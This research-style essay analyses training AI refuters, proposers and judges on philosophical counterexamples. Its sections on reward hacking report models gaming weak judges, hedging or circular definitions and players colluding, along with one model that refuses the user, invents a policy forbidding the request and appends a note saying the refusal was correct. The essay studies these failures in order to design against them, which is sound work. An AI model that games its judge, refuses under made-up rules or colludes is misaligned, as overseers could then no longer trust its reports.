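A refuter can leave the decisive detail vague. Lying might be defined as saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone. The refuter writes, "Mara has doubts about the sales figures but tells her boss they are right. She is lying, though she doesn't believe the figures are wrong." If her doubts are strong, she more or less believes they are wrong, and the definition covers her. If her doubts are mild, it isn't clear that she is lying. The case seems to work only because a reader can imagine strong doubts when judging whether she lied and mild ones when applying the definition.

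The refuter can also pick a borderline case and assert the verdict. If the proposed definition of stealing is taking someone's property without permission, the refuter can describe a customer who walks off with a bank's cheap pen and add that this is obviously not stealing. People would disagree about the pen, and the refuter hides that by saying "obviously".

Citing an authority has a similar effect. A refuter attacking the definition of a weed as a plant growing where nobody wants it could say that botanists class dandelions as weeds even when someone grows them for salad. "Weed" isn't a botanical category, but a judge may not know that. Model judges may be especially open to such appeals. One counterexample in Drucker and Mahowald's study used children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five raters said that this isn't a game, but the model judge accepted the case, citing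 developmental psychologists and game theorists.

Some tricks depend on misreading the definition. Suppose that forgiving someone means giving up resentment towards them. "The bank forgave Tom's debt, though it had never resented him" switches from forgiving a person to cancelling a debt. Or suppose a vegetarian is someone who doesn't eat meat. An uncharitable refuter could offer as a counterexample a man who loves steak but isn't eating any at the moment.

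A case can also be too strange for anyone to judge. For example, a refuter might write, "A cloud of gas as wide as a galaxy spends a million years half-intending to meet another cloud. It has made a promise, though it has communicated nothing." A judge that has to answer yes or no may just agree with the refuter.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward worthless work. If breakfast is defined as a meal that people eat in the morning, a night-shift nurse who has breakfast at 6 p.m. is a genuine counterexample, and so is a baker or security guard who does the same. The refuter could collect a point for each, although they all reveal the same small fault.

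### Surviving without defining anything

A proposer that earns a point whenever its definition survives a round could hedge, for example by writing "a friend is, in most cases, someone you like and trust to a suitable degree". It could then dismiss any counterexample as an unusual case or one with an unsuitable degree of trust. It could also give a circular definition, such as "a game is an activity that people take part in as players". Or it could write a list, such as "a vehicle is a car, a bus, a bicycle or anything else of that kind", in which the last phrase covers whatever the refuter finds.

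A program could reject definitions containing "usually" or "in most cases", but it would have trouble with "suitable". Telling the proposer to avoid such wording and long lists of exceptions may not be enough either. Drucker and Mahowald's models wrote such lists despite being told not to, and they weren't rewarded when their definitions survived. That reward would give a proposer another reason to write long definitions, since refuters do badly against them.

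### Five versions of one bad case

If we call a counterexample bad whenever a human rater rejected it, Drucker and Mahowald's model judge accepted 47% of bad counterexamples (96 of 204 rater-case pairs). If a refuter submits five versions of one bad counterexample and the judge's verdicts are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.53⁵, or about 96%.

Independence means that the verdict on one version does not help predict the verdict on the next. That is unrealistic, because all five versions have the same flaw and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it again. The ratings in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* barely changed when the researchers reworded a critique. If a judge always treated the five versions alike, the chance that it accepts at least one would stay at 47%. A judge's actual behavior is probably between these two extremes. For example,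 it might accept each version 80% of the time for half the bad cases and 14% of the time for the other half. The average is still 47%, but the judge would accept at least one of five versions about 76% of the time.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of extra attempts at writing computer programs. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them itself. With one program per problem, it accepted about 47%, and 27% worked. When it could pick its favourite of the 16, it accepted about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of them worked. If its verdicts had been independent, it would have accepted at least one of the 16 programs more than 99.9% of the time, so the verdicts were clearly correlated.

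A rule against resubmitting cases wouldn't solve this problem, because training usually samples 8 or 16 attempts at the same task and compares their scores. If the judge gives them all the same verdict, the refuter learns nothing from the comparison. If the judge accepts some versions of a bad case and rejects others, the refuter learns whatever distinguishes the accepted ones, which may just be the wording.

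### What happens to quality as training continues

The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model played the part of human raters, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its ratings. Gao and colleagues then selected or trained answers to please a small model and checked what the large one thought of them. When they generated many answers and kept the one the small model liked best, the large model's score followed this formula:

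*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

*d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would normally write, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score rises until *d* = *α*/(2*β*), then falls, returning to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more ratings improved the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods that don't use a separate reward model, and correcting for a preference for long answers didn't eliminate it.

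More recent experiments use language models as judges, and some found no initial improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, using judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of a model and a judge, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. Rewarding correct answers directly improved the larger model by about five points, so the judges were responsible for that model's poor results.

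The wrong answers that fooled these judges were mostly fluent. In one, the model worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A bad counterexample can also have a mistake in a single step even though every sentence sounds plausible.

In Zhou's main experiment, a model trained on its own verdicts about mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When it could reason at length, it got about 84% right before training, and after training its acceptance rate was only about nine points above its accuracy. The much larger gap at low accuracy is a concern for counterexamples, because a refuter facing a nearly correct definition has few valid counterexamples to find.

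Critics can game a judge as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it kept the critic from explaining some objections clearly.

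Tasks without a single correct answer show a similar pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give medical advice, using a judge that scored its answers against a list of criteria. A stronger judge also graded the model every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

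A model seems to find a judge's weakness sooner when the feature the judge wrongly rewards is more common in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge towards features such as certain words and self-praise. In one set of tasks, the model was exploiting the favoured words by about step 116 but took until step 478 to exploit self-praise. The favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared less often. Good counterexamples often point to the exact clause they refute, so if a judge is biased towards answers that quote clauses, a refuter might exploit that bias early.

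The most elaborate trick comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small model against a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that forbade it, mark the end of its response, and then add a note saying that the refusal was correct. The trick also fooled stronger judges that weren't used in its training. On a public test of creative writing, the model beat the comparison model about 90% of the time. A refuter could similarly end its story with a note saying that a reviewer has confirmed every condition.

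### Remedies

Using several judges helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from the same judge, but without a critic the model still learned to exploit that judge. Judges from different companies are better, but they make many of the same mistakes. After Zhou's model had trained on its own verdicts, a panel of three judges from different families unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers. Training against such a panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. A panel also costs several times as much to run as a single judge, and if it has to be unanimous, it will reject more good cases.

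A more capable judge is worth using, but it doesn't solve the problem. Within each family of models that Wang tested, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found that larger judges that don't reason only delayed the decline. Better instructions may not help much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred wording, and refining the judge's prompt didn't fix this.

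Checking a case clause by clause should catch many misreadings and missing conditions, but the judge can still get individual clauses wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against separate criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Judges also accepted answers that merely mentioned the right topic, or gave credit for claims the answer never made.

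A judge of counterexamples could be required to quote the sentence in the story that meets each condition, and a program could confirm that the sentence is there. This check would have exposed the gap in the story about Mara, but it would also reject some good cases, because good stories leave a lot unsaid. Yang and colleagues instead ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, which raised the stronger judge's late scores by up to seven points. Their remedy is less suitable here, because a case that fails even one of the conditions for a counterexample does not refute the analysis.

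The judge could also reach its own verdict, such as whether Mara lied, before reading the refuter's comments. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute each answer accepted 72% of wrong ones, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. Answering first would make appeals to authority and words like "obviously" much less effective, unless they were in the story itself. But the method may work less well in philosophy. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, and a weaker judge of computer programs did slightly worse when it had to answer first. The case of the bank's pen may have no correct answer.

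Scoring importance as well as validity would reduce the reward for the baker and security guard counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald's raters scored each counterexample from 1 for a trivial edge case to 5 for a fundamental flaw, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' consensus. That is good enough to be useful, but the refuter could game an importance score too, for instance by calling every fault fundamental. It might be simpler to give a single reward for all the cases that one repair would fix.

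One could instead reward a refuter when its case leads to a better definition. The evidence on similar rewards for critics is mixed. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), critics trained this way wrote clearer, more usable critiques than critics trained on a model's preferences, which wrote fuller but vaguer ones. But *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding critics only for how the answer turned out after revision didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A refuter needs that ability, so it is probably safer to keep rewarding validity directly.

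Penalties for rejected attempts are easy to add, and we can estimate how large they should be. Suppose an accepted attempt earns 1 point, a rejected one loses *c* points and passing earns 0. A bad case that the judge accepts 47% of the time earns 0.47 − 0.53*c* on average, which is negative only if *c* is more than about 0.89. With a penalty of 1, an average bad case loses 0.06 points, while a case that a human rater would accept earns about 0.75, since the model judge accepted 84 of those 96. But a bad case that the judge accepts 80% of the time still earns 0.6, and the refuter will pass whenever it estimates its chance of acceptance at below half, even if it has a promising idea. The refuter also needs the option to pass, because if training only compares attempts with one another, replacing scores of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1 changes nothing.

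Human audits can detect gaming that the judge misses. If a rater agrees with 47% of the accepted cases at the start of training and that rate later falls to 20%, a sample of 50 accepted cases will nearly always reveal the drop. Rating a philosophical critique usually takes 5 to 15 minutes, so the audit would take between 4 and 13 hours. The sample has to come from the latest stage of training. Auditors can also be fooled, as earlier work that Zhou cites found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead people.

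The audited cases could also be used to retrain the judge, but the benefit of each additional case may shrink quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that when ratings are the limiting factor, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement that a thousand comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. The result assumes that people choose what to compare in advance, so ratings aimed at the judge's latest mistakes may help more.

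Held-out cases with settled verdicts, such as the story about Paul's wife and the two hospitals, are a good way to choose a judge before training. They can't reveal gaming during training if the judge stays fixed, because its verdicts on those cases won't change even as the refuter learns to fool it on others. It would be better to give the refuter some definitions that everyone knows are correct, such as "a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself". Whenever the judge accepts a counterexample to one of these, the refuter has fooled it. But a refuter that recognises such definitions could learn to offer no counterexamples to them and still fool the judge on "friend" and "knowledge".

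## Training a proposer and a refuter against each other

A refuter that keeps attacking the same definitions soon runs out of faults to find. If a proposer learns to repair definitions at the same time, the refuter gets new and harder ones. A simple version of this game has three roles:

- The proposer sees the current definition and every counterexample the judge has accepted so far, and writes several possible repairs.
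- The refuter sees only a definition. It describes a case or passes.
- The judge sees the definition and the case, but not the refuter's comments. It decides separately whether the definition covers the case and whether the concept applies, and accepts the counterexample if the two answers differ.

The refuter earns 1 point for an accepted case, loses 1 for a rejected case and gets 0 for passing. A definition's score is the share of the refuter's attempts that fail to refute it. Training then makes each player's better-than-average attempts more likely and its worse-than-average attempts less likely.

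### One round with gifts

Suppose the first definition is that a gift is something handed over without payment, and the refuter makes four attempts.

| Refuter's attempt | Does the definition cover it? | Is it a gift? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library lends Ana a novel for free | Yes | No | 1 |
| A driver hands his wallet to a mugger | Yes | No | 1 |
| Ana knits Ben a scarf for his birthday and hands it to him | Yes | Yes | −1 |
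| Pass | | | 0 |

The average is 0.25, so the refuter becomes more likely to write cases like the first two and less likely to pass or to write cases like the scarf.

The proposer now sees the novel and the wallet and writes three repairs. The refuter attacks each of them four times.

| Repair | Accepted counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Something handed over willingly and for good, without payment | A man returns a lost umbrella to its owner | 0.75 |
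| Something handed over without payment, except in a loan or a robbery | The umbrella, and an official who serves a court summons | 0.5 |
| Something handed over in the way that makes it a gift | None | 1 |

The first repair is the best of the three, but its score is exactly average, so training does not reinforce it. Training favours the third repair, which is circular. The proposer therefore learned to write empty definitions even though the judge made no mistakes in this round.

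### How two players can help a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training two models against each other under a weaker judge. It compares the judge to a computer program with limited time, which can answer some questions by itself and others if it is given a short piece of evidence to check. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. For example, a completed grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. If single cases are quick to check, a counterexample is a certificate that a definition is wrong, though there is no obvious certificate that a definition is right.

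A second player makes up for some of this. Let H(D, x) mean that the judge finds that definition D gets case x right. The claim that some definition of at most 30 words gets every case right is then:

∃D ∀x H(D, x)

In a two-move game, the proposer chooses a definition D, the refuter chooses a case x, and the judge checks only whether x is a counterexample to D. If both play perfectly, the proposer wins exactly when a definition without counterexamples exists, because a perfect refuter would find a counterexample to any other definition.

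Longer games can settle harder questions. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are below 8, and correctly answers four. That commits her to three primes from 8 to 15. Bob knows there are only two, so he picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. She says there is one prime from 8 to 11, which leaves two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. Two more steps like this force her to say, for example, that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5, without ever counting the primes. The game would take about 20 steps for a million numbers.

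Irving and colleagues (2018) show that with enough moves, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places the judge has to check need only grow logarithmically with the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of checks. In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing players chose the pixels.

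These results assume that the judge gets the last step right, which is a safe assumption for "15 is not prime". In the definition game, the last step is a verdict about a case. When people are evenly divided about the case, as they are about Gerald and the house among façades, more debate may not produce a right answer. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

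### Flaws that nobody can find

The theory also assumes perfect players, but real players can get stuck. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Finding one can be so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty. Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false but can't say which, so he loses.

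This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it also arose naturally in earlier experiments. A proposer can exploit it, but a refuter can't easily do so because a counterexample is short. A definition with a hundred words of conditions and exceptions almost certainly has a fault somewhere, and the refuter may be unable to find it. Something like this may have happened in the late rounds of the Counterexample Game.

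Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of looking for the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a claim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob has rejected her argument without finding the flaw, and she can't show that he was wrong about anything.

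They prove that Bob can always find such estimates with computing power not much greater than Alice's. (The version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem.) But Bob can also defeat some good arguments by doubting every step a little. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the steps add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. They measure stability by ρ, the largest factor by which the argument can multiply a doubt. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4.

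Arguments for definitions are much less stable. Suppose the proposer divides all possible cases into ten kinds and argues that the definition is right about each. A 1% doubt about each kind can add up to a 10% doubt about the definition, so ρ is 10, and each further kind raises it. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the players divide the argument. With two divisions, that is 1/64 for the drug and 1/1,000 for the definition. The method saves a lot of checking only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims, and here the two are equal. The method would protect the refuter from a proposer who hides faults, but it could also reject a correct definition.

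### Self-play with a checker

Self-play has worked well where a program can check the results. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write Rust programs and proofs that they work. A proposer writes a specification, which states what a program should do for every permitted input. A solver makes several attempts at the program, and a checker called Verus accepts an attempt only if the proof shows that the program meets the specification. The share of attempts that pass measures how hard the problem was. The proposer then receives a few old problems labelled from "easy" to "impossible" and writes a new one of a requested difficulty.

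The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on three sets of problems. In the last two columns, the solver had practised on the same problems, but without human solutions.

| Test set | Earlier system, examples only | Practice without new problems | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24% | 34% | 66% |
| MBPP | 6% | 4% | 37% |
| HumanEval | 7% | 6% | 19% |

The gains also carried over to unfamiliar problems. A solver that started from the first set and practised with self-play scored 25% on the second set and 16% on the third, while one that practised without new problems scored 11% on both.

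The two sides in that system cooperate, whereas in *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) they compete, as a proposer and a refuter would. One model plays both proposer and solver. As proposer, it receives an answer, such as a person's name, and searches the web for facts to build a difficult question from. As solver, it tries the question several times, doing its own searches. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail.

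A proposer could win this game by asking questions that have no answer. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the solver every document the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, and discard the question if the solver still can't answer it. They report improvements on all their benchmarks without any human labels. Definitions need a similar filter, because a proposer can also win by being unclear. Another model could first try to apply each definition to some ordinary cases, such as a birthday present and a purchase in a shop, and only the definitions it can apply would go to the refuter.

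A perfect checker still doesn't guarantee that the problems are worth solving. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study two models, a conjecturer that writes theorems and a prover that tries to prove them. They treat the theorems as a network, in which two theorems are linked if every prover of the relevant type would find them about equally hard. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to their neighbours. If every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially.

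But these may be the wrong theorems. Chen and Li point out that the conjecturers in earlier systems drifted towards theorems that were longer and more complicated but no deeper, such as ever more elaborate sums. One team had to filter out the inelegant ones. Chen and Li suggest measuring how many other theorems lie within a few steps of those the prover knows. A prover with six theorems in one corner of the network of theorems then scores lower than one with three in each of two corners. A refuter could be rewarded in the same way, so that counterexamples involving a loan, a robbery and a lost umbrella would count for more than counterexamples involving three kinds of loan.

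### Self-play without a checker

Without a checker, a model can be trained by treating its own most common answer as the right one. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) had a small model write mathematics problems and answer each one several times, and rewarded every answer that matched the majority. The model's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Much of the gain on linear equations may have little to do with mathematics, since rewarding only the answer's format raised accuracy to 55%.

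Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tried something closer to philosophy in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, when ChatGPT was the best model available to them. They trained a language model called DebateGPT by having it debate itself. A program called ArgRank determined which side was winning. It used another model to estimate how strongly each statement supported or contradicted each of the others, then rated a statement highly if other highly rated statements supported it, much as a search engine ranks web pages by their links.

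The results were weak. The final DebateGPT beat the untrained version in 59% of 64 debates, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in twelve. ArgRank agreed with the majority of three human judges in 54% of 35 debates. A more traditional method, which required a person to translate each debate into logic and decide which claims to prefer, agreed in 80%. The model that estimated support for ArgRank couldn't reliably tell valid arguments from invalid ones, which seems to have been one cause of the weak results.

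Their idea of bounded defensibility may be more useful than the model. They define the defensibility of a position A as:

δ(A) = the smallest *d* such that an opponent with *d* times the defender's power can reliably beat A

Power here means computing resources multiplied by how efficiently a debater uses them, and the opponent may argue from any position. If δ is 10, only a much stronger opponent can defeat the position. If it is 0.1, an opponent with a tenth of the defender's power can. For definitions, one could simply count how many attempts a refuter needs. "Something handed over without payment" is refuted on the first attempt, while a good definition might survive thousands. This count is more informative than recording only whether a definition survived, but it depends on the judge. Another problem is that Bricman and colleagues give a tautology infinite defensibility, so "a gift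 is a gift" would rank highest.

### How the players could fail together

Rewarding the proposer for being informative as well as for surviving discourages empty definitions. To measure informativeness, the trainer replaces "gift" with a made-up word, gives the definition to another model, and asks it to sort 20 new cases that people have already judged, half of them gifts. "Something handed over in the way that makes it a blick" gives the model almost nothing to go on, so it would get about 10 right. With the repaired definition, which says the thing is handed over willingly and for good, it might get 17. If the reward is the survival score multiplied by this accuracy, the circular definition gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the repaired one gets 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64, so training favours the repaired one.

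A shared blind spot is harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues chose not to check the solver's answers against the proposer's, because two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If both players and the judge have learned from textbooks that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, the refuter will win points for attacking definitions that match what most ordinary people think. And if none of them notices that a bank transfer can be a gift without anyone handing anything over, the words "handed over" will stay in the definition however many rounds they play. Refuters from other companies would help with the second problem if their blind spots are different, and people could supply cases from outside the game.

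The players could also learn to collude, without any agreement, if the payoffs let both gain. Suppose the proposer loses 1 point when the refuter finds a fault and earns 2 for repairing it. The proposer can then write "a gift is something handed over willingly and for good, without payment, on a weekday". The refuter earns a point by citing a present given on a Sunday, the proposer deletes the last three words, and both end up a point better off. They can't both gain in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is also safer to reward the proposer only for its final definition than for each repair.

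Even honest players can drift from how people use a word. Suppose the judge learns from cases it accepted earlier, and one of them relied on the verdict that a real gift creates no expectation of anything in return. Later definitions will include that condition, and the judge will become more confident of it. After enough rounds, the players may agree on a concept that excludes most birthday presents between friends. Nothing inside the game would reveal the mistake, because the definition would match the verdicts. To prevent this, the judge should learn only from verdicts that people have given, including some on recent cases.

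### Whether negative feedback is the better signal

In a game about counterexamples, the proposer mostly learns what is wrong. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that this is an advantage. When people judge which of two answers is better, they weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking. No finite set of comparisons captures all that, so models learn substitutes such as agreeing with the user. Errors are supposed to avoid this problem. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is wrong whoever asks, and one can check it without knowing what a perfect answer would be. Each new prohibition also rules out more answers without readmitting any. Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions, nearly any answer still allowed will be acceptable, and compares this with Popper's account of science.

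Cheng's paper has no new experiments and relies mainly on *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which by Cheng's account found that punishing wrong solutions to mathematics problems, without rewarding right ones, works as well as standard methods. Cheng argues that this works because the model already gives right answers some of the time. Suppose it gives the right answer 50% of the time, one wrong answer 30% and another 20%. Removing the first wrong answer raises the right one to about 71%, and removing the second raises it to 100%. But if the model never gives the right answer, removing wrong ones can't produce it. A model can probably already give a decent definition of "gift", but it may not be able to give a correct definition of "knowledge", since philosophers haven't found one for it to learn.

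The claim that prohibitions eventually leave only acceptable answers is also doubtful for definitions. Settling 20 cases rules out all but one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of classifying them, but infinitely many definitions classify those 20 correctly and go wrong elsewhere, including one that just lists them. An empty definition breaks no prohibition. Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness may need positive feedback, and being informative is one of those qualities for a definition.

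*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. This is a reason to train on counterexamples, because a good one shows where a plausible definition fails.

It is more practical to ask which of the judge's verdicts are reliable. Verus never accepts a wrong program but sometimes rejects a correct one, so Wilf and colleagues trained their solver only on accepted programs to avoid penalizing correct work. This purely positive feedback worked very well. The model judge in the Counterexample Game was reliable when it rejected a counterexample, but not when it accepted one and thereby judged the proposer's definition wrong. Negative feedback from such a judge works well for training the refuter but poorly for training the proposer.

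## What training on refutation leaves out

Suppose this training produced a model that finds a counterexample whenever one exists and never offers a bad one. In the 1950s it could have shown Ayer and Chisholm that their definitions of knowledge were wrong. It might not have been able to suggest better definitions, because finding a fault in a definition doesn't require knowing what should replace it.

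### Skills that earn no points

The refuter never practises inventing a new theory or distinction. Suppose someone defines an object's weight as the amount of matter in it. A brick on the Moon is a counterexample, since it contains as much matter as it did on Earth but weighs about a sixth as much. A proposer could add "when the object is on Earth", and the new definition would survive most attacks. Physicists did better by distinguishing mass from weight, which also explains why the brick is lighter. A proposer that must return a single definition, and earns points when it survives, has little reason to look for such a distinction.

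A refuter also earns the same point whether the theory it attacks is worthless or the best one available. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory, supposed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet, but there wasn't one, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. The observations were correct both times, so rechecking them wouldn't have shown which response was right. Astronomers had to weigh each conflict against everything else Newton's theory explained.

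Some definitions survive only because the question behind them is confused. Wittgenstein's example was the phrase "It's five o'clock on the sun". Someone could define this to mean that it is five o'clock in Greenwich. A refuter can't find a clear counterexample, because nobody has any judgments about what time it is on the sun, so the definition gets a perfect score. A person who understands clocks would point out that the time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky, so the phrase has no meaning yet.

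The reward also doesn't teach a model when to stop repairing a definition. In the Counterexample Game, Drucker and Mahowald set the number of rounds, so the models never had to decide that a definition was good enough or that the whole approach had failed. A customs officer who needs a definition of "gift" for a form can stop after two or three repairs, but a philosopher on the tenth exception may need to start again from a different idea. Rewarding good stopping decisions looks fairly easy. The trainer could let the proposer stop after any round, then score its last definition on new cases and subtract a little for each word.

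### Whether skill at refutation carries over

A model doesn't need a reward for every skill if practising one improves the others. Some evidence supports this for tasks whose answers a program can check. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a small model that learned to criticise computer programs. On four kinds of logic puzzle unrelated to programming, it scored 6.1 points higher on average than the original model, and about 4 points higher than a version with ordinary training in programming. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports a method that rewards a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer. It beat a standard method on science questions and programming, although the models had practised only on mathematics.

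The evidence about philosophical arguments is weaker. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested how well ten pairs of models ranked critiques. The models in each pair were the same or closely related, but only one used long reasoning, which companies are thought to train mainly on mathematics and programming. The reasoning model did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the uncertainty. Their best guess was that training on mathematics and programming doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

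A newer experiment shows that reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.8 judge arguments, but not that the model learned to reason about them from mathematics. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that the model's ranking error was 0.065 when it rated critiques immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first, a fall of 23%. For the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, reasoning reduced the error by only 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100. But the experiment compared reasoning with no reasoning, and in 2025 even the models without the special training could write out an analysis before giving a rating, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

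Skill at one part of a task may also not carry over to another. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, warn that a model can produce correct answers yet be unable to tell valid reasoning from plausible mistakes. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small model to build countermodels, it got slightly worse at judging which conclusions follow.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index can't yet show whether refuters improve at anything else, because it doesn't score anything that models write. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a score for models' own arguments, but their method rates critiques, not new theories. A more direct test would be to train a model only as a refuter, have it define concepts it hasn't practised on, and ask people to compare its definitions with the untrained model's without knowing which is which.

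### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" means from ordinary situations, and philosophical reflection helps them decide how to apply it in strange ones. Advanced AI systems will have to do this often, because they will make decisions unlike any that people have made.

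Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of this by default, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy. The main difficulty is whether the system will actually extend our concepts in ways we would endorse on reflection. There may be no objectively correct way to extend them. Two people could start from the same moral practices, extend them differently, and disagree about medical experiments on pigs. We may still want AI to extend them in *our* way, even if we can't say exactly what that is.

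Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but it is less clear whether an emotional speech is. An AI that can predict how people will respond to whatever it says will constantly face unclear cases, and it can't always ask for guidance. It may foresee that people will approve of its plan under one description and object under another, so its choice of description determines their response. The surveys about Paul and the hospital, in which changing the question reversed some majorities, suggest this is a realistic worry.

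A refuter could search for cases in which an AI's working definition of manipulation conflicts with people's judgments. This would mostly test capability, and only on cases simple enough for people to judge. A model could write excellent counterexamples to a definition of manipulation and still manipulate people. Training its disposition would require rewarding what it does when such a case comes up during another task. Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of people reasoning in situations like that, in preference to the broader theoretical arguments of academic papers.

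Carlsmith also points out that the hardest cases to classify are often the least important. If we value life, we may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive, but the features that make this doubtful also give us less reason to care. Rewarding valid counterexamples could lead a refuter to collect many such cases.

### Plausibility and truth

Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for more than a decade, is less confident that AI will become good at philosophy in time. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai asks what would happen if AI overtook people in most areas while its philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, when it might be too late to stop.

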